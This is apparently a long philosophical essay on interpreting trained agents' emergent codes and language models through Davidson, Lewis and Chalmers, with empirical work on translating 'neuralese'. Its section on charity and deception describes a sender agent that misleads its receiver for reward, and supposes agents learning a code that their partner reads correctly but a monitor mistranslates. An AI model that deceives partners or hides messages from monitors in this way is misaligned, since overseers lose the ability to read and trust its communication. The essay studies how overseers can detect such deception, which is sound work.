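People do make mistakes, so an interpreter can't simply choose the reading with the fewest. Davidson's example uses two sailing boats, a ketch and a yawl, which differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken one boat for the other. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, though, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch, so charity overrides the dictionary meaning. If the boat were far away in fog, you would keep the dictionary meaning and assume that he had misjudged the mast. Davidson later argued in "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) that even people who share a language interpret each other this way.

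The philosopher Richard Grandy thought that an interpreter should aim to understand a speaker, even where that means less agreement. His principle of humanity, from "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), directs an interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires whose connections to each other and to the world are as similar to our own as possible. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him isn't a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man at the party with a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted Paul's remark to be true would take it to be about the man in the garden. Grandy takes it to be about the man in view, because anyone could mistake the water for a martini, but nobody could explain how Paul came to have a belief about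 the stranger outside.

Davidson's mature view was closer to Grandy's than the slogan about maximising agreement suggests. He already allowed for "explicable error" in 1974. In a passage from *Problems of Rationality* (2004), quoted on Lander University's page about charity (2005), he describes the aim as making a person's speech and other behaviour intelligible. The interpreter must still find the person mostly correct and coherent, but a false belief with a good explanation can count in favour of a reading.

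Timothy Williamson argued instead, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), that the best interpretation attributes as much knowledge as possible. Suppose a man who wrongly thinks he can read faces looks at a stranger and forms a dozen beliefs about her life. All are false of her but happen to be true of another woman he has never met. An interpreter who maximised true belief would have a reason to say he was thinking of the other woman. Williamson's interpreter would not, because lucky guesses aren't knowledge. The man does know a few things about the woman he is looking at, such as that she is standing there, so his thoughts are about her.

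Grandy and Williamson would probably agree about the party and the face-reader. They differ more over speakers whose minds are unlike ours. Grandy's interpreter asks what people would believe or want in the speaker's position, which may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar kind of mind. Williamson's interpreter asks what the speaker is in a position to know, a question that applies even if the speaker's mind isn't human-like. To answer it, the interpreter needs an account of how the speaker gets information and a judgement about what counts as knowledge, which philosophers dispute almost as much as meaning.

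### People who reason badly

Psychologists have found mistakes in reasoning that are too common and too regular to dismiss as slips. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to students a woman called Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had been concerned with social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. The philosopher Stephen Stich used such results to argue that people can be systematically irrational, and that an interpreter who assumes otherwise will misunderstand them.

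On a more charitable interpretation, the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "believable". But this can't be the whole explanation, because 57% still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement.

Davidson's reply allows that the students were wrong about Linda. The psychologists could identify the error only because they took the students to mean the usual things by "and", "bank teller" and "more probable". They could assume this because the students use those words sensibly nearly all the time. If a student had accepted "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" while denying that Linda was a bank teller, and had done the same with every other pair of sentences, the psychologists would have concluded that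 the student meant something else by "and", not that the student had a deeper kind of irrationality.

Davidson also tried to explain how someone can be irrational and still be rational overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with a case of two people. I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you begin to crave a look at it. My desire has caused your craving without giving you a reason for it. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen within one mind if it has partly separate divisions. A wish in one division may cause a belief in another without being evidence for it, while each division remains fairly coherent.

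These replies show that interpretation requires some basic rationality, but they don't show how much, and Davidson set no threshold. Once an interpreter may attribute errors that can be explained, the choice between two readings can depend on which errors the speaker is prone to. We know a good deal about human errors from experiments, but an interpreter facing an unfamiliar speaker would have to learn about the speaker's errors and meanings together.

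### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson agreed with Quine that several theories of what a speaker means can fit all the evidence equally well, but he didn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared such theories to temperature scales, where 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit are both correct readings of the same temperature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that meaning is the structure that all the acceptable theories share.

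Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves comparisons between differences in temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and the same steps in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 77, keep the same ratio. But the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as 10 reflects only the choice of scale, because 68 isn't twice 50. The comparison with temperature scales therefore supports Davidson if every adequate theory of a speaker preserves the relations we care about.

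Proxy functions pass this test because a rule converts one manual into the other without changing any message's truth conditions. Mixing the ordinary and colour-swap manuals for the sample protocol is the same kind of mistake as reading a Celsius thermometer as if it were in Fahrenheit.

"It is 20 degrees Celsius" and "It is 68 degrees Fahrenheit" can both be true, but "'Gavagai' refers to rabbits" and "'Gavagai' refers to everything except rabbits" seem to contradict each other. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that genuine indeterminacy has to make sense to someone interpreting another speaker, so an interpreter must be able to accept both theories at once. Davidson's solution was to treat the choice of language like the choice of temperature scale. "Gavagai" refers to rabbits in one possible language and to something else in another, and we can take the speaker to be using either language,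 as long as we don't mix them. This works for reference, where the two descriptions have the same consequences for every whole sentence.

It works less well when theories assign beliefs differently. Jeffrey's decision theory provides a clear example, because different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities can produce the same preferences. To convert one pair into another, we can multiply each probability by 1 + D/3, where D is the sentence's old desirability, and divide the desirability by the same amount. For Kurt, the result is:

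| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Es regnet" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Desirability of "Es regnet" | 3 | 1.5 |
| Desirability of its negation | −1 | −1.5 |

The average desirability is zero on both measures. As long as nothing in Kurt's ranking has a desirability of −3 or less, both measures rank all his sentences in the same order, so no choice he makes could distinguish them. On one measure he thinks rain unlikely, and on the other he thinks it as likely as not. An interpreter could decide between the measures by finding out directly which sentences Kurt finds more probable, but Davidson hoped to derive that from preferences. Without such evidence, the truth of "Kurt doubts that it will rain" depends on which measure the interpreter has chosen, just as the truth of "twice as hot" depends on the temperature scale.

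Some of the earlier rival manuals also fail the test. No conversion reconciles the manual that translates "ax" as a forecast with the one that translates it as a report on past objects, or the two theories that a linguist might attribute to Quine's foreign physicist. Davidson could say that such manuals rarely fit equally well once an interpreter has applied charity to all of a speaker's sentences and choices. That may well be true of people, who say and do a great deal, but he didn't prove it. If two manuals did fit equally well but disagreed about whether a speaker had told the truth, their shared structure would do little to resolve the disagreement.

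### Could there be a language nobody can translate?

Davidson also argued that we can't make sense of the idea of a language that can't be translated at all. He was arguing against thinkers who held that different languages or scientific traditions organise the world through incompatible sets of concepts. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed this about Hopi and English, and the historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution work in different worlds. Davidson observed that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn described the old science very well in modern terms.

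Davidson thinks that if we can't translate a set of noises, we have no reason to call them speech, but he wants to argue for this rather than just assert it. He considers a possible way around it, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. We would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they told us so, we might begin to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

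Davidson's main argument examines what could make something a language, apart from our ability to translate it. He considers the suggestion that a language organises reality or experience. Organising requires separate things to arrange. Somebody can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but nobody would understand an instruction to organise the closet itself without its contents. If speakers of the other language sort the same things as we do, we share enough with them to begin translating.

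Another suggestion is that a language fits the whole of experience, past and future. Davidson replies that saying a theory fits all possible evidence just means that it is true. An alien scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable. He thinks we can't separate truth from translation, because Tarski's test for a definition of truth uses translation into a language we already know.

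Partial failures of translation are easier to understand, but for Davidson they don't reveal a different scheme either. We can identify them only against a background of successful translation, and even then we can choose whether to attribute them to different concepts or different opinions. He also doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because he argues that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same.

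Edward, in *Conceptual schemes, analytic truths, and organizing the Pacific Ocean*, argues that one of Davidson's arguments seems to rely on analytic truths, sentences that are true purely because of what they mean, although Davidson rejected them. The claim that one can organise only something with parts does look like one. This may not seriously weaken the argument, since Davidson could treat the claim as an ordinary one that nobody disputes. *Talking lions and lion talk* (1989) defends his overall argument but maintains that it depends on a principle other than charity. If so, rejecting charity isn't enough to refute it.

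Thomas Nagel raised a more troubling objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand general relativity, although other people do, and there might be beings whose understanding exceeds ours in the same way. Davidson could answer that a nine-year-old can translate enough of what adults say to recognise it as talk, so translation fails only in part. But the part we couldn't translate might be very large. Davidson's argument seems better at showing that we could never establish that a language was wholly untranslatable for us than at showing that no such language could exist.

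Kuhn replied in 1983 that learning a language isn't the same as translating it. A historian can learn what eighteenth-century chemists meant by "phlogiston" and teach the word to others, even though no modern term has the same meaning. If the interpreter may add words to English, far fewer languages will be untranslatable. "Matched", our word for red circles and blue squares, was a small addition of this kind. Davidson's argument is most convincing when we allow such additions, because its conclusion is then only that we could eventually explain any language in terms we understand.

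Denson (2025) applies Davidson's argument to large language models in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. He is replying to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who holds that such a model produces genuine language but builds a self-contained world of its own. On her account, a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" but can't connect either word with the sea. Denson agrees that the output is real language but denies that there is a separate world behind it. He argues that when we notice that a model has invented a fact, we rely on having understood the rest of its output as being about the same things we talk about.

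Denson argues that the calculations inside a model are not the kind of untranslatable scheme that Davidson ruled out. Turning text into vectors and back isn't translation, he says, so there is no failed translation to explain. He compares the calculations to the electrical activity in a human brain, which makes speech possible without being a language. This is convincing for the internal workings of one model, but it is less clear what he should say about vectors that one model sends to another, since those serve partly as messages.

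Denson also departs from Davidson in thinking that we interpret a model's sentences without supposing that the model believes anything or holds anything true. He suggests that the output still concerns our world because the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text shape it as a whole, though not sentence by sentence. He adds that this indirect connection with the world leaves models very different from human speakers.

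Davidson introduced charity to settle whether a speaker has a false belief or means something unusual by a word. If the speaker has no beliefs, that choice disappears. When a model calls a ketch a "yawl", a reader who attributes no beliefs to it can still judge the sentence false by the ordinary meaning of "yawl", which comes from the people who wrote the training text. A protocol that developed without any human text has no ordinary meanings to rely on, so its interpreter would need some other reason to be charitable.

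## When is charity towards trained agents justified?

Davidson himself was wary of extending charity to machines. A charitable interpreter assumes that the speaker has beliefs, that those beliefs are mostly true and coherent, and that the speaker notices much the same features of the world as the interpreter. Ordinary people meet all these conditions, but a trained agent may meet only some of them, so an overseer needs separate evidence for each.

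### Davidson's doubts about dogs and computers

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a squirrel through a wood and ends up barking at the wrong tree. We readily say that the dog believes the squirrel is in that tree. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson asks whether the dog also believes that the tree is an oak, or that it is the oldest tree in sight. We can't clearly tell from the dog's behaviour. He holds that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and can burn.

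Davidson's main argument is that a creature must grasp the contrast between true and false belief to have any beliefs at all, and that it can acquire this grasp only by interpreting the speech of others. For example, someone who expects to find a coin in her pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because she realises that her belief was false. If Davidson is right, creatures without language have no beliefs. That is hard to accept, since a dog can presumably be wrong about a squirrel without having a concept of error. Some defenders take Davidson to claim only that nobody could confirm that such a creature has thoughts. Even this weaker claim would leave an interpreter with no firm basis for charity towards it.

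Davidson left open whether computers fall short of rationality only because of their origin. But he thought that an observer who knew nothing of a heat-seeking missile's history could reasonably, though falsely, guess that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will help. In his view the guess is false because those wants and beliefs belong to the people who built the missile.

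In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson considered the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a computer thinks by its typed answers to an interrogator, and argued that such answers could not show this, however good they were. The interrogator can't see how the machine's words connect with things in the world, and so can't tell what the machine means by them, or whether a programmer supplied all the meaning. Davidson was willing to rely on outward behaviour but thought the test hid too much of it, so he wanted the interrogator to watch the machine respond to objects that both of them can observe.

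Davidson also required a history. He imagined a person who says "That's a dog" in front of dogs but learned the word from "cogs", creatures that only look like dogs. This person's word "dog" applies to cogs. Davidson thought a computer that has never encountered either can't mean dogs by "dog", even if its sensors and program make it answer correctly every time. *Davidson on Turing* (2005) contests this step, arguing that Davidson's view of concepts as causal relations to objects misled him about Turing's problem.

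The sample protocol does better than Turing's computer on both counts. An overseer can watch the sender respond to red circles, and the sender encountered red circles throughout its training. But the sender has learned about only two colours and two shapes. In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson considers a computer that can give the departure time of a flight from Turin. He denies that the computer knows when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is or where Turin is. A system has to contain much of the basic information that people have before an interpreter can treat any of its states as a belief. Language models come closer to this than the sample sender, at least in the amount of information they contain.

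It can also be hard to tell what a message is about. Davidson held that we can locate the cause of a creature's response only when a second creature responds to the same cause, which he called triangulation. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, replies that triangulation doesn't show whether a thought is about an object in the world or the pattern of stimulation the object produces. Similarly, an overseer and a sender may both respond to a red circle while the message "a" tracks a pattern in the numbers that reach the sender's network.

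### Success in place of belief

Unlike Davidson's interpreter, an interpreter of trained agents has a precise record of what counted as success. Suppose the sample protocol isn't quite perfect, and the sender sends "bx" for one red circle in fifty. A translator could say that "b" means "blue" and these messages are mistakes, or that "b" means "blue, or occasionally red", which makes every message true.

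The reward gives an interpreter a reason to prefer the first manual, even though the second makes more of the messages true. For these agents, a mistake is a message that loses them reward. When the sender sends "bx" for a red circle, the receiver picks the blue circle and the pair earns nothing, so training has worked against this use of "b" and in favour of the usual one.

This supports a weaker form of charity, which assumes only that the agents are competent at the task they trained on. The translator interprets the messages so that they are correct in the uses that earn reward. The translator doesn't have to decide whether the sender has beliefs, and an overseer can measure the agents' competence instead of arguing for it. The receiver's only information about the target comes from the messages. It would be right 25% of the time without them, and it is right 99.5% of the time with this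 slightly faulty sender.

An agent's measured success justifies charity only about the abilities its task required. If every red object in training was large, we can't tell from a sender's success whether it is competent about colour or about size. The competence also belongs to the sender and receiver together, since a sender that performs well with its own partner may fail with a receiver from another training run. Success may also have nothing to do with the messages, as Lowe and colleagues found with agents that earned their rewards while ignoring each other's messages.

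Davidson could reply that this treats the agents like the missile, whose apparent aims are really those of its builders. That seems right about the reward, which people chose. But it doesn't apply to the code, because no designer had any belief about what "a" would stand for. The interpreter has to work that out from how the agents use it.

### Translating by matching beliefs

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, turned an assumption of this thin kind into a method of translation. They used "neuralese" for the vectors that trained agents exchange, though people now also use the word for language models that reason in vectors. In one of their games, two cars that could not see each other each had to reach a goal without colliding. At every step, each car's network sent the other a list of 64 numbers. The numbers might have encoded the car's coordinates, or only whether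 it was entering an intersection, and it was impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

The method treats a message and an English phrase as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Let x_a be what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes. The belief that a message z produces is the probability of each possible x_a, given z and x_b:

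β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

The mismatch between a message z and a candidate translation z′ is the average difference between the two beliefs, over the contexts in which speakers would use them:

q(z, z′) = E [ KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p′), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q.

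Bayes' rule gives the probabilities for the agents' messages, because anyone can run the trained networks and see what they send in each situation. For English, Andreas and colleagues fitted a model to people's descriptions and messages, including more than 2,000 messages they recorded in close to 400 driving games between pairs of people. The method therefore needs no bilingual examples, but unlike translation from message patterns alone, it requires data on the situations in which both kinds of message occur.

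The translator calculates these "beliefs", and Andreas and colleagues accept that neither people nor networks generally compute them explicitly. The method therefore doesn't depend on answering Davidson's question about whether machines have beliefs.

Matching beliefs also doesn't assume that agents talk as most people would. Suppose some human drivers report their absolute position and others report it relative to something else. A conventional system picks the phrase people use most often in the same situations, so it may choose the popular strategy even if the agents follow the rare one. Matching beliefs recovers the rare one, provided that some people use it and its messages match the agents' exactly. If no human strategy matches, the method still returns the closest phrase on its list, even if the match is poor.

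### What the guarantee assumes

Andreas and colleagues prove that a translation that preserves beliefs also roughly preserves success. The proof assumes a rational listener, one that chooses the action with the highest expected reward given what the message shows about the speaker's situation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mismatch q is at most D, then:

expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D)

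By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is D, the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to any event differ by at most √(D/2), on average over contexts. Replacing one belief with the other therefore changes the expected reward of any fixed way of acting by at most √(D/2). The proof makes this replacement twice, once to compare the two actions under the translated belief and once to return to the true belief, so the two changes add up to at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

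With D = 0.005, the translated pair loses at most 0.1. With D = 0.5, the bound on the loss is 1, the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing.

Andreas and colleagues call their notion of rationality fairly weak. It allows the speaker to use a poor code and requires only that the listener respond as well as possible given that code. They think any sufficiently flexible network trained by gradient descent is likely to do this. That is plausible for messages the listener often received in training, but less so for rare or unfamiliar ones, because training did little to improve its responses to them. An overseer who relies on the guarantee should therefore check how the listener responds to the messages that matter most.

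### Should "hexagon" become "many" or "few"?

Preserving beliefs and preserving successful action can require different translations. Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with two languages, one that has a name for each of three shapes and another that has only the words "few" and "many" to describe the number of sides. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size.

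To fill in the details, suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely. The translator has to put "hexagon" into the poorer language:

| Translation of "hexagon" | What the listener believes | Chance of pulling the right lever | Divergence from the true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | Hexagon or octagon, 1/2 each | 1/2 | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| "few" | Triangle | 1 | Infinite |

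"Many" leaves the listener uncertain about the size, but everything it believes is compatible with the truth. "Few" makes the listener certain of the wrong shape but ensures that it chooses the right lever. The formal guarantee doesn't help here, because √(2 × 0.69) is about 1.18, which is more than the largest possible reward.

If the listener also pulls "small" on hearing "many", a translator who uses "few" for hexagons will score perfectly. Anyone who judged the translation by the pair's success would find nothing wrong with it, even though the listener would be mistaken about every hexagon.

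A translator who applies charity must therefore specify what to maximise. One who wants people and agents to work together may reasonably choose "few". Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they also wanted people to understand the system, and an overseer usually has the same reason to do so. The conflict doesn't arise in the sample protocol, because English has a phrase for every object and the same manual preserves both.

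### How well the translations worked

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on the driving game and on two games in which a listener had to identify one of two colours or one of two bird photographs. They compared it with random translation and with the conventional method of choosing the most probable phrase given the message. Matching beliefs did best on colours and birds, in both directions. A simulated human listener scored slightly higher with translated colour messages than with human ones, which suggests that the agents' code was more informative than the people's. The translations of bird messages suggested that the agents relied on coarse features such as size and colour.

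The driving game was much harder. In one test, a listener read a message and guessed which of two situations the speaker had been in, so a random guess would be right half the time.

| Speaker and listener | No translation | Random | Conventional | Matching beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | 85% | | | |
| Human to simulated human | 77% | | | |
| Agent to simulated human | | 50% | 45% | 57% |
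| Human to agent | | 50% | 45% | 61% |

Matching beliefs was the best of the three methods, but its 57% was only slightly better than chance. Another agent reached 85% with the original messages, so the English translations kept only about a fifth of the improvement over chance. The simulated listener used in place of a person agreed with real human judgements 77% of the time on this game.

A second test replayed human drivers' moves and translated their messages for an agent. The agent's average reward was 1.54, compared with 1.49 with conventional translation and 1.35 with random translation. Pairs of agents using their own code earned 1.93. Completion rates varied little, at 67% with each of the first two methods and 64% with random translation. An overseer who saw only the completion rates might think the translations were nearly as good as a common language, even though they had lost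 most of the information about the speaker's situation.

### Agents that also succeed on noise

To match beliefs, a translator must describe the situations that the agents might be distinguishing. If the translator uses human concepts but the agents sort the situations by something else, even the best available phrase may mislead. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied how far agents trained on photographs share our concepts.

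The agents played the two-photograph game described in the first section. The photographs came from 463 categories, and each pair showed two different ones. A vision network already trained to classify photographs turned each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. The sender then chose one of 100 symbols. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two categories, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. The second version should favour a code for categories, because the agents can't rely on details of a picture that only one of them has seen.

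Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the lists of numbers with random ones that represented no object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training game | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

They also measured how similar each pair of pictures was inside the sender, inside the receiver and in the original input, and then correlated the three sets of similarities. In successful runs of the same-photograph game, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input's. The similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

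The result on noise shows that success at the game is no evidence that the agents have concepts such as "beaver", because they can succeed without any objects to recognise. It doesn't show that they lack such concepts, since people who know what beavers are could also tell a partner which of two random patterns was darker on the left. The similarities are better evidence about how the agents treated real photographs. In another test that supports the same conclusion, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise inputs was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, as one would expect if its symbols carried comparisons.

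In the second game, the agents were right 83% of the time even though they saw different photographs, so they must have used features that pictures of the same category tend to share. Translating a symbol as "beaver" would still go well beyond that evidence.

Later work has changed the task so that shallow codes fail. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) used a game in which the receiver had to find the target among 128 images. Agents with a vision network pretrained on human labels developed the codes that best captured the objects in the pictures. Agents with vision networks trained from scratch could do about as well when the sender and receiver saw separately cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of each image, since a code for exact pixels is of little use when the two agents never see the same pixels. Having the agents predict how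 far an image had been rotated also helped, even without the full set of distortions. Adding noise to the sender's image mostly made the game harder.

With this remedy, an overseer can justify charity about concepts without assuming that the agents resemble people. If only codes that track objects can succeed at the task, success is evidence that the agents track objects. But each distortion also removes something the agents might have communicated. In the sample protocol, recolouring the objects separately for each agent would prevent the agents from learning a useful word for "red".

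*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that most such experiments use fixed, pretrained vision networks, so they show how the code relates to its input but not how the agents have learned to see. Rane and colleagues add that even when the similarities among a network's internal representations match those among ours, the network may not use the corresponding concepts as people do.

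### How charity can hide deception

So far the agents have shared a reward, so neither could gain by misleading the other. Suppose instead that a sender sees either a red or a blue object, each with probability 1/2. It sends "a" whenever the object is red. When the object is blue, it sends "a" half the time and "b" the other half. The probability of red after "a" is then:

P(red | a) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

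If "a" means "red", it is false one time in three. If it means "red with probability 2/3", it is accurate every time. A translator who tries to make the messages as true as possible will choose the second reading and find no deception.

The same trick works for any sender, however dishonest. The translator can always read a message as stating the probabilities that the message produces, and by Bayes' rule those probabilities will match the sender's behaviour. Matching beliefs always reads messages this way, because it calculates β from how often the speaker sends each message in each situation. It would translate "a" as something like "probably red". That is good advice for a listener, who should give red a probability of 2/3, but it conceals that the sender could see a blue object when it sent some of these messages.

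Davidson's principle concerns what speakers believe, so it doesn't require an interpreter to treat every assertion as sincere. A liar can say "It is raining" without holding the sentence true. An interpreter can often detect a person's lie from their other behavior. The sample sender only sends messages, so its interpreter needs other evidence.

The agents' rewards provide some. Suppose the receiver earns 1 for picking the right colour, while the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver picks red:

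| Object | Message | Share of rounds | Receiver's pick | Receiver's reward | Sender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | a | 1/2 | Red | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | a | 1/4 | Red | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | b | 1/4 | Blue | 1 | 0 |

The sender averages 3/4, compared with 1/2 if it always sent "b" for blue. The receiver also averages 3/4, less than the 1 it would get from an honest sender but more than the 1/2 it would get by guessing. It is therefore better off listening, even though the sender exploits it in a quarter of rounds.

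Theorists of signalling disagree about whether deception depends on what a signal means. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X, but X is false. The signal "a" fits this definition if X is "the object is red", but not if X is "the object is red with probability 2/3", so a translator has to choose a manual before applying the definition.

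In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms avoided this by using probabilities. A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that isn't actual or lowers the probability of the one that is. If the sender regularly sends misinformation that benefits it and harms the receiver, the signal is deceptive. When the object is blue, "a" raises the probability of red from 1/2 to 2/3, and the sender gains a reward while the receiver loses one. On this account, the sender deceives the receiver whichever manual the translator prefers.

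Skyrms's notion of misinformation covers much harmless vagueness, though. If a cooperative sender has only one message for red and orange objects, sending it for an orange object raises the probability that the object is red. The conditions about benefit and harm have to exclude such cases, so the diagnosis depends on the agents' interests.

In his 2011 review of the book, Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished uses of a signal that help sustain the practice of sending and responding from uses that depend on the others to sustain it. The receiver picks red after "a" because it gains by doing so when the object is red. If the sender sent "a" only for blue objects, the receiver would do better to stop picking red. The uses for blue objects therefore depend on the uses for red ones, which gives a reason to translate "a" as "red" and count a third of the messages as false. Skyrms and Barrett reached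 a similar conclusion about the capuchins' alarms by taking a signal's content from situations where sender and receiver have common interests.

The message log alone can't support any of these diagnoses. A sender that shared the receiver's reward but had a faulty camera, which made half of all blue objects look red, would produce exactly the same log. Its messages would be mistakes. An overseer can distinguish the two senders in several ways:

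- The training reward shows whether the sender could gain when the receiver was wrong.
- A better camera should make the honest sender more accurate, but it wouldn't improve the deceptive one.
- If the sender can see what each round is worth to it, the overseer can offer rounds in which misleading the receiver brings no gain. A drop in false messages would point to deception, although a sender that learned a fixed habit might continue anyway.
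- If the sender also has to act, and treats an object as blue after sending "a", then it has distinguished the colour correctly.

Even if two agents have exactly the same reward, this justifies charity only about how they treat each other. Suppose training penalises both agents whenever a monitor translates one of their messages as "blue". They can then earn more reward by using a code that the receiver interprets correctly but the monitor mistranslates. An overseer who trusts the translation because the agents cooperate well is relying on interests that the agents share with each other but not with the overseer.

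## Do a network's internals and training settle what its messages mean?

Quine's linguist can only watch people and listen to them. Someone translating a machine protocol can also read every weight in both networks and look up how training produced them. Quine wouldn't have expected this to settle what the messages mean, because he thought even a complete physical theory of the world would leave the choice between translation manuals open. David Lewis, who invented the signalling game, thought the physical facts could narrow that choice much further.

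### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what every particle in his body is doing, his whole physical history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what he believes, wants and means. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the rest, rather than to give field linguists a method. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed or meant.

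Six principles connect the physical facts with the others:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants roughly what we would if we had lived his life.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of one another.
- **Generativity:** Finite and fairly simple rules give his sentences their truth conditions.
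- **Manifestation:** He is normally disposed to say what he believes.
- **The triangle principle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating speech as more behaviour to explain. He would then use truthfulness to find out what Karl's sentences mean.

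This order of work suits people better than it suits the sample protocol, whose sender only sends messages and so provides almost no evidence for the first step. Truthfulness also requires a speaker to have beliefs about other speakers. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl must want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, believe that his partners want the same, and believe that they expect this of him. Nothing in a small network plausibly amounts to a belief about what its partner expects, so on a strict reading, Lewis's principles give the sender's messages no meaning. An interpreter would have more evidence from an agent that also makes plans and uses tools.

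The principles also make surprisingly little use of what is inside Karl's head. They mention his evidence, his movements and his dispositions to speak. Brain states become more important in the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, where Lewis (1983) says that an interpretation should be a general scheme for assigning attitudes to physical states. The correct scheme is the one that works best for Karl's kind as a whole, even if it works badly for Karl. Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. It still means this in a faulty calculator where the state does something else.

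A network's kind depends on which other networks we group it with. If we include every network trained in the same way from a different random start, no single scheme will fit them all, since Chauhan and Bera's partners from different runs succeeded together only 14% of the time. Exact copies of one network are a better choice. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of the sample sender, and damage to one of them makes it send "bx" for red circles. That copy seems to use "b" for some red objects if we interpret it on its own, but it is making a mistake if we interpret it as one of its kind.

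Lewis conceded Quine's point that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what their parts refer to without some further principle. He also accepted that meanings can be indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises are equally good. But he wouldn't accept that two interpretations might satisfy all the principles perfectly and still differ on Karl's beliefs or the truth conditions of his sentences. He wrote that a proof of this possibility would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

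Lewis fairly called this a credo, since no example could count against it. Any pair of rival schemes would just be a reason to look for a seventh principle. He was less strict in the postscripts, where he allowed that if the best schemes tie and conflict, Karl's meanings are indeterminate to that extent, and that we may choose to attribute to him only what the schemes agree on.

### From physics to computation

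In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) adapts Lewis's problem to AI by starting from the computational facts about a system instead of the physical ones. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment. The interpreter has to use these facts to work out what the system takes to be true, how probable it takes various things to be, and what its goals are.

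Knowing which concepts are active doesn't settle what a system represents, because "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system has a proposition as a goal or merely expects it to come true.

Chalmers proposes a challenge he calls thought logging, in which one system reads another's computational state and keeps a running list of the other's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the logger would have to be selective. But Chalmers points out that the task is much less hypothetical than it was for Karl, because nearly all the computational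 facts about a network are available, while nobody has a record of every state of a person's brain.

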